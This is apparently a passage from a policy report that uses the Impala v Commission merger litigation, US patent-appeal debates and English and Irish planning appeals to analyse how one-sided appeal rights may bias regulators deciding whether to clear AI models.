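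On 24 May, the Commission told the two companies in a "statement of objections" that the merger appeared to be illegal. It thought the majors already had a collective dominant position, which the merger would strengthen. The companies replied in writing and at a hearing on 14 and 15 June. By 1 July, the Commission had drafted a decision clearing the merger, without any new market research, and it adopted the decision on 19 July.

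In that decision, the Commission conceded that the majors' list prices were "rather aligned", but it had not found enough evidence that they were coordinating, mainly because competitors could not easily observe campaign discounts, which the majors often negotiated with shops from week to week. It had also found no case of the majors punishing one of their own.

### Why Impala could sue

Because the Commission had addressed its decision to Sony and Bertelsmann, Impala needed to show direct and individual concern, the test that keeps most campaign groups out of the EU courts. The Commission does not seem to have disputed that it passed. According to the European Court of First Instance's *Judgment of the Court of First Instance (Third Chamber)* (2006), the Commission asked the judges to dismiss the case as unfounded, which is an argument about the merits rather than standing. (This court is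 now called the General Court.)

Impala had two advantages over a campaign group. Its 2,500 member companies competed with the majors, so the merger would change their market. It had also answered the Commission's questionnaire, sent a separate submission against the merger and attended the June hearing. EU judges generally accept that a competitor that takes part in this way stands apart from everyone else if the merger affects its market position. Someone who merely bought CDs would probably have failed this test, although customers would have paid the higher prices.

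Impala received a non-confidential copy of the decision on 23 September 2004. It sued on 3 December, the last possible day if the limit of two months and ten days ran from receipt of that copy. Taylor, a journalist who covered the case, wrote that Impala had taken "a major financial risk". The judges put the case on a fast track but still took 19 months to decide it. Crowell & Moring's *The European Court Of First Instance Annuls, For The First Time* reports that Impala had to pay a quarter of its own costs despite winning, because the judges thought it had slowed the case down.

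### What the lower court found wrong

On 13 July 2006, the judges annulled the clearance, partly because the Commission had given inadequate reasons for it. The clearance depended on the majors being unable to see one another's prices well enough. The decision discussed this in only three paragraphs, and almost everything in them suggested the opposite. Weekly charts showed which albums were selling, a limited number of customers bought much of the majors' output, and both Sony and BMG had set up weekly reports that covered competitors. Against this, the Commission offered little more than a remark that campaign discounts "could reduce transparency". In Italy, all five retailers who answered the question said the majors knew each other's list prices and discounts, but the Commission reported this as a "majority" indicating "some knowledge".

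The judges also found serious errors in how the Commission used its evidence. To show that campaign discounts were hard to observe, the Commission relied on tables that the merging companies drew up. The tables showed that discounts varied, but not that people in the trade would struggle to work out why.

The Commission also relied on the lack of past retaliation, but the judges held that this did not show that the merger was unlikely to lead to collective dominance. If a threat of retaliation works, nobody has to carry it out, so there may be no examples even in a market where every company is following the common policy. The Commission had to predict, too, whether the merger would create a collective dominant position that did not exist before. It made only a few observations on this question, which the judges called "so superficial, indeed purely formal".

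According to *The Court of First Instance Annuls the Decision* (2006), a press release from the European Court of First Instance, the Commission failed to show that collective dominance was absent or that the merger would not risk creating it. The Commission had claimed only that it lacked sufficient evidence of collective dominance. Sony and Bertelsmann appealed, arguing among other things that this should have been enough.

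### What the Court of Justice corrected

The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 10 July 2008* (2008) identifies several legal errors by the lower court:

- It had treated parts of the statement of objections as established facts. The statement is provisional, and the Commission doesn't have to explain why its final decision differs.
- It had demanded especially convincing evidence from Sony and Bertelsmann because they produced it late. But companies learn the detailed objections only from the statement, so they are entitled to answer them afterwards. Nor did the Commission always have to do new market research before accepting their answer.
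- It had relied on confidential documents from Impala about price monitoring, which Sony and Bertelsmann had not had a proper chance to answer.
- It had assumed that an "industry professional" could work out the pattern behind the discounts, without asking how the majors would coordinate and catch a company that cheated. Impala's members worked in the industry, so it was up to Impala to prove this.

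The Court of Justice also considered the Commission's reasons adequate, which is a separate question from whether they were correct. It accepted that "a certain imbalance" in the decision "may appear unfortunate", but Impala had understood the reasons well enough to challenge them.

The law firm Gibson Dunn (2008) thought the Commission now faced a materially lower risk of appeals by outsiders, because it did not have to explain why it had dropped its objections. The ruling on the "industry professional" probably makes such appeals harder too. A challenger can't rely on general doubts about the evidence and has to explain how the harm would come about.

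Under the Court of Justice's ruling, judges must not replace the Commission's economic assessment with their own, but they must still check that its evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support its conclusion. The Court did not uphold the clearance. It sent the case back to the lower court because that court had examined only two of Impala's five arguments.

### No presumption for or against a merger

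Sony and Bertelsmann's broadest argument failed. They argued that the Commission needs especially strong evidence to prohibit a merger, because a prohibition restricts commercial freedom, and that it must clear any merger it can't prove harmful. On their view, a court reviewing a clearance would ask only whether the Commission had enough evidence for a prohibition. They cited a rule that deems a merger cleared if the Commission misses its deadline. Impala replied that a presumption in favour of mergers would invite abuse, and that the Commission should decide on the balance of probabilities.

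The European Court of Justice found nothing in the regulation that required stronger proof for prohibiting a merger than for clearing it. Both decisions require the Commission to predict the merger's effects by comparing possible chains of cause and effect and finding the most likely one. The rule that a merger is cleared if the Commission misses its deadline is an exception meant to give companies certainty, so it can't support a general presumption in favour of clearance. A complicated theory of harm, such as silent coordination between competitors, may be less plausible than a simple one, but the standard of proof is the same. The Commission must therefore clear or prohibit a merger according to the outcome "most likely to ensue".

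The table compares this equal standard with two other rules. The percentages are invented, since the Court gave none.

| Estimated chance that the merger is harmful | Clear unless harm is proved (75% or more) | Equal standard | Clear only if harm is ruled out (below 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Prohibit | Prohibit | Prohibit |
| 60% | Clear | Prohibit | Prohibit |
| 50% | Clear | No clear answer | Prohibit |
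| 30% | Clear | Clear | Prohibit |
| 5% | Clear | Clear | Clear |

When the evidence is evenly balanced, the equal standard doesn't determine the result, and the judgment leaves open what the Commission should do. A court would probably uphold either decision if the Commission had reasoned carefully, because judges can't substitute their own assessment for the Commission's. There is no presumption in favour of mergers, but if the Commission could not decide before the deadline, the merger would be cleared and could go ahead.

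Thin evidence is a different problem, because it may not show which outcome is likelier. If a regulator clears whatever it can't prove dangerous, a poor investigation leads to a clearance, and the company benefits from withholding information. Under a rule that halts whatever the regulator can't rule out as dangerous, like the one OpenAI chose for GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability, a poor investigation leads to a halt and the company benefits from disclosure. Under the equal standard, thin evidence should support neither decision, since both require a "sufficiently cogent and consistent body of evidence", and the Commission has to keep investigating until it has one.

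The equal standard is difficult to meet when time is short, and in this case the Commission had one month for a first look and four more for a full investigation. Aigner, Budzinski and Christiansen, in *The Analysis of Coordinated Effects in EU Merger Control*, called the standard "ambitious" when the lower court first applied it.

Which rule is best depends on how much each mistake costs. Let q be the chance that a merger is harmful, C the cost of clearing a harmful merger and H the cost of prohibiting a harmless one. The expected cost of clearing the merger is qC and that of prohibiting it is (1 − q)H, so the Commission should prohibit it if

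q > H / (C + H)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cut-off is 50%, as under the equal standard. If a wrongful clearance does nine times as much harm as the other mistake, the cut-off falls to 10%. The harms could plausibly be about equal for a merger that might raise the price of CDs, but this is much less plausible for an AI model that might help someone kill thousands of people. The equal standard could therefore be too lenient for such a model, even though it is stricter than requiring proof of danger.

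### Sony BMG and the second examination

Sony and Bertelsmann had combined their businesses soon after the 2004 clearance. The annulment could have forced them to break up the company, according to International Business Times' *Sony BMG music venture wins EU approval*. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice Overturns CFI's Impala Judgment* explains that their appeal did not suspend the annulment, so they had to notify the merger again. They notified it on 31 January 2007, and the Commission cleared it again on 3 October, still without conditions. By then, Sony BMG had operated for almost 15 months without a valid clearance.

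The European Commission usually has to predict a merger's effects, but when it reviewed the Sony/BMG merger it could look at what had happened. *Commission confirms approval of recorded music joint venture between Sony and Bertelsmann* (2007) describes an analysis of the prices and discounts for every chart CD that the major record companies sold in the European Economic Area from 2002 to 2006. The Commission also examined other theories from companies in the industry, such as coordination over release dates or access to radio airplay. It found no evidence of coordination either before the merger or as a result of it.

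This is fairly good evidence that the first clearance was correct, though its reasoning had been thin. It is not conclusive, because from December 2004 Impala's lawsuit gave the majors a reason to avoid anything that looked like coordination, and because the Commission was checking its own earlier decision. The independent labels were angry about the result, according to The Guardian's *Independents decry approval of Sony BMG merger*, but their lawsuit had led to a far more thorough investigation than the first.

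The second clearance also reduced what was at stake in the appeal. In December 2007, Juliane Kokott, the adviser who later gave an opinion in *Gruber*, recommended upholding the annulment. In *Advocate general says ECJ should reject Sony BMG's appeal* (2007), Agence Europe expected little effect on the company even if the judges agreed with her, because it now had a valid clearance. Impala challenged the second clearance too, and that case was still pending in July 2008, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice confirms first European Commission decision on SONY/BMG merger* (2008). Two months later, the European Commission (2008) let Sony buy Bertelsmann's half of the company, which became Sony Music Entertainment.

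### Competitors as challengers

A common objection to lawsuits like Impala's is that they protect competitors rather than the public. Rivals have most to fear from a merger that lets the new company offer lower prices or better products, which is good for customers. If a merger raises prices, rivals can often raise theirs too. A rival's lawsuit may therefore be a sign that the merger is beneficial, and even a weak case takes up the merging companies' time and money. Impala's motives were mixed, since it complained about consumer choice but also about access to shops, the media and the internet, on which its members depended.

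The judges ruled on the evidence, whatever Impala's motives were. They examined the theory that the majors would keep prices high, which would have harmed the public. Few customers would sue over a small rise in the price of a CD, even if they had standing, so a rival may be the only challenger with enough at stake. Rivals also know the industry, and Impala had obtained documents about how the majors monitored prices. It had difficulty using what it knew and finding out what the Commission knew. FutureMusic's *European Court Annuls Sony/BMG Merger* reports Impala's complaint that opponents of a merger have few rights and extremely limited access to the Commission's file.

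Rivals have not often succeeded, either. In July 2008, the lawyers Brandenburger, Janssens and Aitken noted that *Impala* was the only case in which the lower court had overturned an unconditional clearance under the merger regulation. This doesn't show how many weak cases rivals bring, but it suggests that they can't easily use the courts to block a competitor's merger.

A more serious weakness is that rivals have no reason to challenge a harmful merger from which they would also profit. An AI developer might have a better chance than a campaign group of showing that a decision to clear a rival's model was of direct and individual concern to it. But if it relied on the same lenient reading of a capability trigger for its own models, it would not want a court to reject that reading.

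## Appeals open only to refused applicants in patent and planning law

Impala could take the European Commission to court for clearing a merger, but many legal systems let only the applicant appeal, and only against a refusal. US patent law worked roughly like this until 2012, and English planning law still does. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment, but nobody can ask for a cleared model to be reassessed. Some legal scholars argue that one-way appeal rights make officials too ready to approve applications and loosen the rules over time. These rights probably do push officials towards approval, though other pressures can outweigh this. The evidence that they loosen the rules is much weaker.

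### How one-way appeals could loosen patent law

A US patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. To get one, an inventor must persuade the Patent and Trademark Office that the invention is new, useful and not obvious, among other things. If the office refuses, the inventor can appeal to the office's appeal board and then to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. If the office grants the patent, the inventor has nothing to appeal, and in 2011 other people had almost no way to appeal either.

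Masur (2011), in *Patent Inflation*, argued that this asymmetry leads the office to grant too many patents and the court to widen what counts as patentable. His argument runs as follows:

1. The court makes the rules on what is patentable, so the office's leaders have little personal stake in them. But appeals cost the office money that it could spend on examiners, and reversals damage its leaders' reputations.
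2. The office can avoid both by granting any patent that the court might plausibly allow. It therefore draws its own line somewhat more generously than the court does. It can't grant everything, because Congress, the president and companies that use patents would object.
3. Inventors expect the office to be generous and send it more doubtful applications.
4. Most of the refusals that reach the court concern inventions that existing law excludes. The court usually upholds these refusals, which leaves the law as it was.
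5. Panels of three judges hear most appeals, and the judges differ a great deal. In figures from Allison and Lemley that Masur cites, individual judges voted for a patent's validity in anything from 33% to 76% of cases. Now and then, an inventor draws a generous panel, which reverses the refusal and sets a precedent for a wider view of what is patentable.
6. The office moves its own line further out to keep its margin of safety, and the cycle repeats.

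The judges could also tighten the law when deciding an appeal against a refusal, but they rarely need to, because they can usually uphold the refusal under the existing rules.

Bad patents sometimes reach the courts, when an owner sues someone for infringement and the defendant argues that the patent is invalid. But these cases put little pressure on the patent office. Courts typically decide them more than eight years after the grant, and the office isn't a party. In 2010, the office granted more than 1,100 patents for every infringement case that the Federal Circuit decided. Masur also assumes that infringement cases loosen the law about as often as they tighten it, because parties tend to settle cases with an obvious outcome.

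He contrasts patents with environmental rules. Industry can sue if the US Environmental Protection Agency makes a rule too strict, and environmental groups can sue if it makes the rule too lax, so the agency risks reversal either way. One-way appeals also exist in other areas, such as disability benefits and criminal trials, where prosecutors can't appeal against an acquittal. But a wrongly granted benefit costs only the government, whereas the owner of a bad patent can sue companies that had no part in the patent office's decision. A false clearance of an AI model could likewise harm people who had no part in the decision.

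In support of his theory, Masur points out that the court reversed the office in only about 12% of appeals between 1997 and 2010, compared with about 20% for civil appeals in general. But an office that applied the law well would also have a low reversal rate. The office also has other reasons to grant patents too readily. Examiners earn bonuses for finishing applications, and granting a patent is the quickest way to finish one. An unpublished study by Retnasaba found that approvals jumped in September, when the bonus year ends. Masur doesn't claim to have ruled out such causes, only that the problem would persist without them.

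### Ouellette's test of the court's rulings

Ouellette (2011), in *What Are the Sources of Patent Inflation?*, accepted that the patent office errs on the side of granting patents, but doubted that reversals of its refusals had loosened the law. To test this, she read the Federal Circuit's 324 written rulings on patentability from 1990, 2000 and 2008 to 2010. Most came from infringement suits, and only 60 came from refusals of new applications.

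Just 25 of the rulings could have driven the loosening that Masur describes:

- nine that reversed the refusal of a new application
- nine that vacated such a refusal, meaning that the court set it aside and told the office to reconsider
- seven that reversed or vacated a decision against an existing patent that the office had re-examined

These rulings changed little. Five of the nine reversals were not binding precedents, and no court had cited them. The best example of loosening that Ouellette could find concerned which uses of a product count when someone wants to patent its appearance. In another case, the judges vacated a refusal but decided, on their own initiative, that many of the inventor's claims were not patentable at all.

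Other courts and writers also cited the 25 rulings less often. They averaged 70 citations each, compared with 149 for all 324 rulings, and 0.8 citations that a legal database classed as positive, compared with 5.5. The difference remained statistically significant after she allowed for the age of each ruling. She acknowledges that citations are a rough measure of importance. Infringement rulings, for example, often deal with several issues, so later courts have more reasons to cite them.

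In the same essay, Ouellette checks how one-sided the appeals were. Outsiders already had a few ways to contest a granted patent within the patent office. In the year to September 2010, the office's appeal board received 12,634 cases, of which at most 96 could have been appeals against a grant. Ouellette gives this share as 0.008%, but by her own counts it is about 0.8%, which is still low enough for Masur's premise to hold.

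Masur (2012), in *Inflation Indicators*, replied that he would expect reversals to be rare, because the office grants patents to avoid being reversed. In his view, a few reversals can change the law if they all point in the same direction and the other rulings cancel out. This is a fair answer to the count of 25, but it doesn't explain why those 25 mattered so little, and he hasn't shown that the other rulings cancel out.

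Masur's better evidence comes from a textbook. Ouellette had mentioned that ten of the more than seventy Federal Circuit cases in the textbook's chapter on patentability reversed a refusal. Masur puts this at 13.3%, whereas the 25 rulings make up 7.7% of her sample, which suggests that reversals are more likely than other rulings to be important. If the textbook's ten cases are all outright reversals, the fairer comparison is with the nine in her sample, or about 3%, which strengthens his point. He also objects that a five-year sample could easily leave out the few reversals that mattered. Even so, about 86% of the textbook's cases were not reversals of refusals, so such reversals can't be the main way the court shapes the law unless most of the other cases had no overall effect.

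Before 1982, a different court heard appeals from the patent office, and it too heard only appeals against refusals. If one-way appeals loosened the law, Ouellette finds it odd that the law loosened so much more after 1982. Masur answers that all the judges of the earlier court sat together on each case, so an inventor could not win by drawing a generous panel of three. This is a good answer, but it makes the loosening depend on how a court assigns its judges as well as on who can appeal.

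### A rival explanation

Ouellette suspects that infringement suits did more to loosen the law. Courts presume that a granted patent is valid, so a defendant must prove invalidity by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than showing that it is more likely than not. If this standard requires judges to be 75% sure that a patent is invalid, the cases that don't settle will tend to be those in which the chance of invalidity looks close to 75%. If the judges uphold half of these patents, they will uphold many that the office should have refused under its ordinary standard. Later applicants can then cite those rulings to support similar inventions.

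Masur objects that judges would have to take the high standard seriously when they uphold a patent, then forget it when a new applicant relies on the ruling. He thinks it more likely that they ignore it throughout. But such forgetting is plausible, since Ouellette found only one of 324 rulings in which the court discounted an earlier decision because it had used a different standard. If she is right, letting outsiders challenge approvals can itself loosen the rules when the challengers have to meet too high a standard of proof.

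She also gives the Supreme Court more credit than Masur does, both for loosening the law and for tightening it. Two of its rulings, in 1980 and 1981, opened the way to patents on living organisms and on processes that use software. Both cases began when the office refused an inventor a patent, so they are in a sense better examples of Masur's mechanism than any in her sample. But the Supreme Court made it easier to reject obvious inventions in 2007, and narrowed the kinds of invention that qualify for a patent in four rulings between 2010 and 2014. A court with an interest in the subject can evidently reverse the drift, if there is one. That would not necessarily make the office less generous, because the office could stay more lenient than the court whatever standard the court set.

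Masur proposed a better test of his theory, which was to compare rules that decide whether an invention is patentable with rules that matter only in infringement suits, such as those on whether an inventor misled the patent office. If his theory is right, the patentability rules should have loosened more, because refused applicants never appeal over the other kind. Neither he nor his critics carried out that test in the exchange.

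### Whether the office fears reversal

*Who's Afraid of the Federal Circuit?* (Rai, 2011) questioned the claim that Ouellette had accepted. Rai, who had been a senior official at the patent office in 2009 and 2010, thought Masur exaggerated how much its leaders worry about losing in court.

She gives three examples of the office repeating an argument that the court had already rejected, which suggests that avoiding reversals was not its main aim. It refused patents on genes that it considered obvious, lost in 1993, and lost again in 1995 after making the same case. It lost over software in 1989 and again in 1994, after its leaders had enlarged an internal appeal panel to ensure a refusal. For several years, it insisted that examiners could use common sense to decide that an invention was obvious, although successive panels of judges criticised it for doing so.

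Masur replies that an organisation with thousands of examiners can't change course after a single ruling, and that two losses on a question don't amount to defiance. The office was already granting many gene and software patents before it lost for the second time. That weakens Rai's first two examples, but it does less to explain the enlarged panel, which was a deliberate step by the office's leaders rather than an individual examiner's decision.

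Rai also describes pressure to refuse patents. In the late 1990s, the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, worried that companies would patent gene fragments whose function nobody knew, and that scientists would then need many licences for further research. After the agency pressed the patent office, the office adopted stricter guidelines in 2001, which the Federal Circuit upheld in 2005. Technology companies complained about vague patents, and in 2008 the office decided to reject any claim with two plausible meanings, a stricter rule than the court's. Generous rulings also bring in more applications, so the office has a reason to resist such rulings when it has a backlog.

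Masur accepts that such pressure can make the office stricter than the court. He considers this consistent with his theory, since the same concern for reputation that makes officials avoid reversals also makes them listen to powerful critics. But this makes the theory harder to test, because it can attribute leniency to fear of appeals and strictness to outside pressure. A more modest claim is still defensible, that one-way appeals push officials towards approval and some other pressure is needed to counter this.

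### A regulator with invented costs

A simple example shows how large the push could be. Suppose a regulator must either clear or halt an AI model that has a chance q of being over the trigger. A false clearance does the public 4 units of harm and a false halt does 1. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. As in the merger example, a neutral regulator, one that cares only about harm to the public, halts the model if the expected harm from clearing it (4q) exceeds that from halting it (1 − q), that is, if q is above 20%.

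Now suppose that only halted developers can appeal. The legal fees, staff time and embarrassment of appeals add an average of 0.5 to the regulator's loss from each halt, counting halts that nobody appeals. Its expected loss from halting is now 1 − q + 0.5, so it halts only if q is above 30%, even though nobody has bribed or threatened it and it cares about the public as much as before.

The change affects only models with a 20% to 30% chance of being over the trigger. Take 100 models that each have a 25% chance. The neutral regulator halts them all, and the 75 false halts cause a loss of 1 each, or 75 in total. The regulator that faces one-way appeals clears them all, and the 25 false clearances cause a loss of 4 each, or 100 in total. The bias therefore increases the public's loss by 25. If few models fall within that range, the bias does little harm.

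Let a be the regulator's expected appeal cost for each halt, b its expected appeal cost for each clearance, and B the blame it expects for each false clearance. It then halts the model if

q > (1 + a − b) / (5 + B)

| Extra costs to the regulator | It halts if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 0.5 per halt | 30% |
| 0.5 per halt and 0.5 per clearance | 20% |
| 0.5 per halt and 0.25 per clearance | 25% |
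| 0.5 per halt and 2.5 in blame per false clearance | 20% |
| 0.5 per halt and 10 in blame per false clearance | 10% |

The line moves back to 20% if clearances carry the same expected burden from appeals as findings that the trigger was met. Giving outsiders the same formal right of appeal as developers is not enough to achieve this. If outsiders have less money than developers or can't see the evidence, they will appeal less often, and the line may move only part of the way back.

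More accurate appeals would not remove the bias either. If reviewers never made a mistake, only wrongly halted developers appealed, and each appeal counted as a loss of 0.5 for the regulator, the line would still move to about 27%. This is because the regulator would incur that loss for false halts but not for false clearances.

The regulator's motives matter more. If the regulator gave the public's costs only half their proper weight, the same appeal cost of 0.5 per halt would move the line to 40%. Masur's patent officials are closer to this case because they have little stake in where the line should be.

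Fear of blame pushes the regulator back toward caution, because if a cleared model caused a disaster, the public would want to know who had cleared it. In the table, blame of 2.5 for each false clearance exactly cancels the effect of one-way appeals, and blame of 10 makes the regulator twice as cautious as it should be. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration have long complained that blame makes it too cautious, since people notice the patients an approved drug harms but seldom the ones who die waiting for a drug the agency has delayed.

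Officials fear blame less when a mistake is less likely to be discovered. If exposure of a false clearance would bring the regulator 10 units of blame, and the chance of exposure is one in four, the expected blame is 2.5. A dangerous drug given to millions of people usually leaves evidence, but a model may be over the trigger for years without anyone misusing it, or investigators may never connect it to the attack it made possible. Officials may also expect to have left their posts before a false clearance is exposed, whereas an appeal against a halt arrives within weeks.

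### Challenges to granted patents since 2012

Rai explains that Masur proposed letting outsiders contest patents within the office and then appeal to the court if they lost. Congress had just done much of this in the America Invents Act of 2011. The Act's main procedure, inter partes review, began in September 2012. Anyone except the owner can ask the office to reconsider a patent on the ground that earlier publications show the invention was not new or was obvious. The challenger has to show a reasonable likelihood of success on at least one of the patent's claims. If the office agrees to a review, three administrative judges on its appeal board normally decide within a year. To win, the challenger needs to show only that the patent is more likely than not invalid, a lower standard than in an infringement suit.

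More people used the new procedures than Masur had predicted. He expected few to do so because a challenger who lost could not raise the same arguments again in court. An older version had attracted 224 cases in 2010, a record at the time, and all but 28 related to existing lawsuits. Between 2021 and 2023, the board resolved 4,053 challenges, more than 1,300 a year. By one count, it found patents invalid at a steady rate of about 42% from 2012 to 2024, close to the rate in the courts. Challengers choose patents that seem both weak and worth fighting over, so this rate does not show what share of all patents are bad.

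Either side can appeal against the board's final decision, so the office can now lose in court for upholding a patent as well as for refusing one. The reform gave outsiders a way to correct mistakes, but it is less clear that it made examiners stricter. When the board cancels a patent, most of the loss falls on the owner, and the examiner who granted it years earlier may have left. The Supreme Court was also tightening the law in the same period, so either change could explain a fall in doubtful patents after 2012.

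Campaign groups gained less than companies did. Anyone can ask for a review, but US federal courts hear only parties who have suffered or face a concrete injury. A patent owner who loses before the board always has such an injury, but a campaign group may not. In 2014, the Federal Circuit dismissed an appeal by Consumer Watchdog, a non-profit that had challenged a patent on human embryonic stem cells under the older procedure and lost. The statute gave the group a right to appeal, but the judges held that the patent office's decision had not injured it because it neither worked with stem cells nor planned to.

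A larger gap lies at the start of the procedure, where the statute bars appeals against the office's decision on whether to begin a review. This mattered less while the office agreed to most reviews, but from February 2025 its new leaders turned down nearly three-quarters of requests without considering whether the patents were valid. They adopted a policy against reviewing patents more than six years old, which covers about two-thirds of those in existence, on the ground that the owners had "settled expectations". The office's director later took over the decision to begin a review from the board's judges and began to issue decisions without reasons. In November 2025, the Federal Circuit declined to intervene for several companies that had objected to the new approach.

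Owners have some reason to want protection for older patents, since they may have built a business on an invention and some had faced repeated challenges. But companies often have no reason to study a patent until its owner threatens to sue, which may happen long after the grant. A time limit also doesn't stop repeated challenges in the first six years.

In 2026, challengers can still ask for a review, but most requests don't lead to one. A patent owner can appeal if the board cancels the patent, but a challenger can't appeal if the director refuses the request. Much of the old asymmetry has returned without Congress repealing the reform, because Congress let officials decide whether to hold a review and barred appeals against that decision.

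### Planning permission in England

English planning law also lets only the applicant appeal. A developer normally needs permission from the local council to build. If the council refuses, imposes unwelcome conditions or takes too long, the developer can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, a government agency, and an inspector decides the application afresh. Neighbours who think the council should have refused cannot appeal. They can only seek judicial review of the decision's lawfulness, within six weeks, and even if they win, the council can grant the same permission again.

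English councils decide around 300,000 planning applications a year and grant nearly nine in ten. Developers and householders bring more than 10,000 appeals a year and win about three in ten. Appeals have often taken around six months in recent years.

Other rules also discourage councils from refusing permission. An inspector can order a council that behaved unreasonably to pay a developer's appeal costs. The government can also let developers bypass a council that loses too many appeals. The usual threshold has been 10% of the council's decisions on large developments. Wrongly granted permissions don't count towards it, since nobody can appeal against them. A council can therefore stay below the threshold by granting more permissions, just as the patent office in Masur's account avoids reversals by granting more patents.

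Yet it would be hard to argue that English councils are generally too willing to approve building. Many economists blame them for the shortage of homes. Councillors depend on local votes, and objectors to a development usually live nearby, while the people who would move in often live elsewhere. Committees sometimes refuse large schemes that their own planning officers recommended. Developers' appeals partly offset this local pressure to refuse, so giving neighbours the same right might make the system less balanced for housing. The case for doing so is stronger where the council has its own reasons to approve, such as owning the land.

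### Third-party appeals in Ireland

Ireland has let objectors appeal since its modern planning system began in 1964. Anyone who commented on an application can usually appeal against the council's decision to grant it. Commenting costs €20 and appealing costs €220. The appeal must arrive within four weeks. Appeals went to a national board, An Bord Pleanála, until June 2025, when An Coimisiún Pleanála replaced it. The appeal body considers the application afresh, as an English inspector does when a developer appeals. The permission does not take effect until the appeal body has decided.

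The figures for Ireland below are approximate and vary from year to year.

| | England | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| A developer whom the council refuses | Full appeal | Full appeal |
| A neighbour who opposes a permission | Judicial review only | Full appeal |
| Use | More than 10,000 appeals a year, all by applicants | Appeals against about 7% of decisions, a little under half of them by objectors |
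| Success | Applicants win about three in ten | Objectors get the permission overturned in about a third of their appeals |
| Time | Often around six months | Target of 18 weeks, which the board missed in most cases in 2022 and 2023 |

On these figures, objectors appeal against about 3% of Irish planning decisions and overturn about 1%. At the same rates, English objectors would bring roughly 9,000 appeals a year and overturn about 3,000 permissions. The inspectors' workload would nearly double. This estimate is rough, because Ireland is more rural and a single house in the countryside can be controversial there.

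The success rate suggests that Irish councils grant a fair number of permissions that an independent body would refuse. It doesn't show that English councils make more such mistakes because nobody can appeal against a permission in England. Irish councils also grant well over 80% of applications, but a stricter system can have the same approval rate as a lenient one, because developers adjust their plans to what they think they can get approved. A proper test would compare similar applications under both sets of rules, or follow one country as it changed its rules.

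Ireland came close to providing such a test. To speed up homebuilding, the government had developers of 100 homes or more apply directly to the national board from 2017 to 2021. No council decided first, so nobody could appeal on the merits. Opponents went to the High Court instead and won many of their cases, often because the board had approved buildings taller or denser than the local plan allowed. At the end of 2021, the government returned these applications to the councils and restored the appeal. The lawsuits can't all have resulted from the loss of the appeal, because other things changed in those years, including national policy on building heights. But people still objected when they couldn't appeal, and a court that finds a legal error usually sends the whole decision back, whereas an appeal body can often solve the problem by changing the conditions.

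### Corruption and obstruction

Supporters of third-party appeals often say that they deter corruption. Planning permission can multiply the value of land, which gives its owner a reason to bribe whoever decides. In Doncaster, in the north of England, a former chairman of the council's planning committee went to prison in 2002 for taking a bribe from a developer. A bribe is worth less if a neighbour can appeal against the permission to an independent body that decides afresh. Being able to go to court does not have this effect, since a corrupt decision may look lawful.

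Ireland's experience gives this argument only limited support. A public inquiry concluded in 2012 that developers had paid Dublin councillors for favourable votes in the 1980s and 1990s, even though third parties could appeal against planning permissions throughout that period. But the corruption it uncovered was concentrated in votes to change the plans that determine what people may build in an area, and nobody could appeal against a plan. Developers may have focused on plans because an appeal could overturn a permission they had bribed councillors to grant, though rezoning a whole area was also worth far more.

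Appeals also give a great deal of power to the body that hears them, so that body can guard against corrupt councils only if someone checks it for corruption too. The deputy chair of An Bord Pleanála resigned in 2022 during an investigation into conflicts of interest, and later pleaded guilty to failing to declare property interests. The board lost other members around the same time, which is one reason it fell so far behind.

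Critics usually object that people will use third-party appeals to obstruct. An Irish permission has no effect until the appeal ends, so even an objector with a hopeless case can delay a development by at least several months for €220. Some objectors have offered to withdraw in return for money, and shops have appealed against new competitors.

Apple's plan for a data centre in Athenry, in the west of Ireland, became the best-known example. The company announced the project in February 2015, and the county council approved it that September. Objectors appealed, and the board approved it in August 2016. Opponents, one of whom had an interest in a rival data centre site, then went to the High Court, which ruled against them in October 2017. Apple gave up in May 2018, while a further appeal was pending. The case shows how much delay a few people can cause, but most of the delay came from the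 court proceedings, which took about 21 months, compared with about 11 for the appeal on the merits. Objectors in England can bring that kind of court case too.

Irish law has several safeguards against abuse. Objectors must comment while the council is considering the application, so they can't hold back their arguments until the appeal. The appeal body can dismiss an appeal that has no substance, or whose only purpose is to delay the development or extract money. These safeguards work better against frivolous objectors than against the developer's competitors, who can afford good lawyers and may have a sound planning argument as well as a commercial motive.

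## What the cases imply for appeals against an AI clearance

Outsiders won several of the challenges in this table, but a win seldom stopped the product or project they objected to.

| Case | Who could challenge | What they had to show | How closely anyone reviewed the decision | Time to a ruling | What winning brought | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's triggers, 2026 | No outsider | No formal test | No outside review | None | Nothing | OpenAI decided for itself |
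| EU AI Act alert | 31 of 60 panel members | Reason to suspect a risk or a wrong classification | The AI Office chooses | Two weeks for a first response | Possible designation | The model stays on the market |
| EU glyphosate extension | Mainly environmental groups | An error in the Commission's refusal to reconsider | Law and reasoning | Almost 3 years | The refusal annulled | Glyphosate stayed on sale |
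| New Zealand glyphosate | Anyone | Significant new information | Lawfulness only | About 2 years | The group lost | Glyphosate stayed on sale |
| US glyphosate | Groups with affected members | No substantial evidence for the finding | Evidence and reasoning | About 2½ years from the finding | The health finding annulled | Glyphosate stayed on sale |
| ClientEarth's Aarhus complaint | Any member of the public | A breach of the Convention | Procedures, not safety | 13 years to a change in the law | Wider internal review | The old rules applied |
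| Klagenfurt retail park | Neighbours, after the EU ruling | An error of law in the permit | Law only | Over 4 years | The permit annulled | The permit stood |
| Bystroe Canal | The affected state | Likely cross-border harm | Experts decided afresh | About 2 years | A finding that the treaty applied | Ukraine dredged the first phase |
| Sony/BMG | A rival, if directly and individually concerned | Errors in the evidence or reasons | Evidence and reasoning | 19 months | A second examination | The company kept trading |
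| US patents since 2012 | Anyone but the owner | The patent is probably invalid | Judges decide afresh | About a year, once accepted | The patent cancelled | The patent stays in force |
| Irish planning | Anyone who commented | The permission was a mistake | An appeal body decides afresh | Target of 18 weeks | Permission refused or changed | Building waits |

These cases are not a representative sample, so a count of wins and losses would prove little. The delays are more informative because they recur under very different laws. Ireland is the only country where a challenge automatically puts the project on hold until it is decided.

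### Which states and groups may appeal

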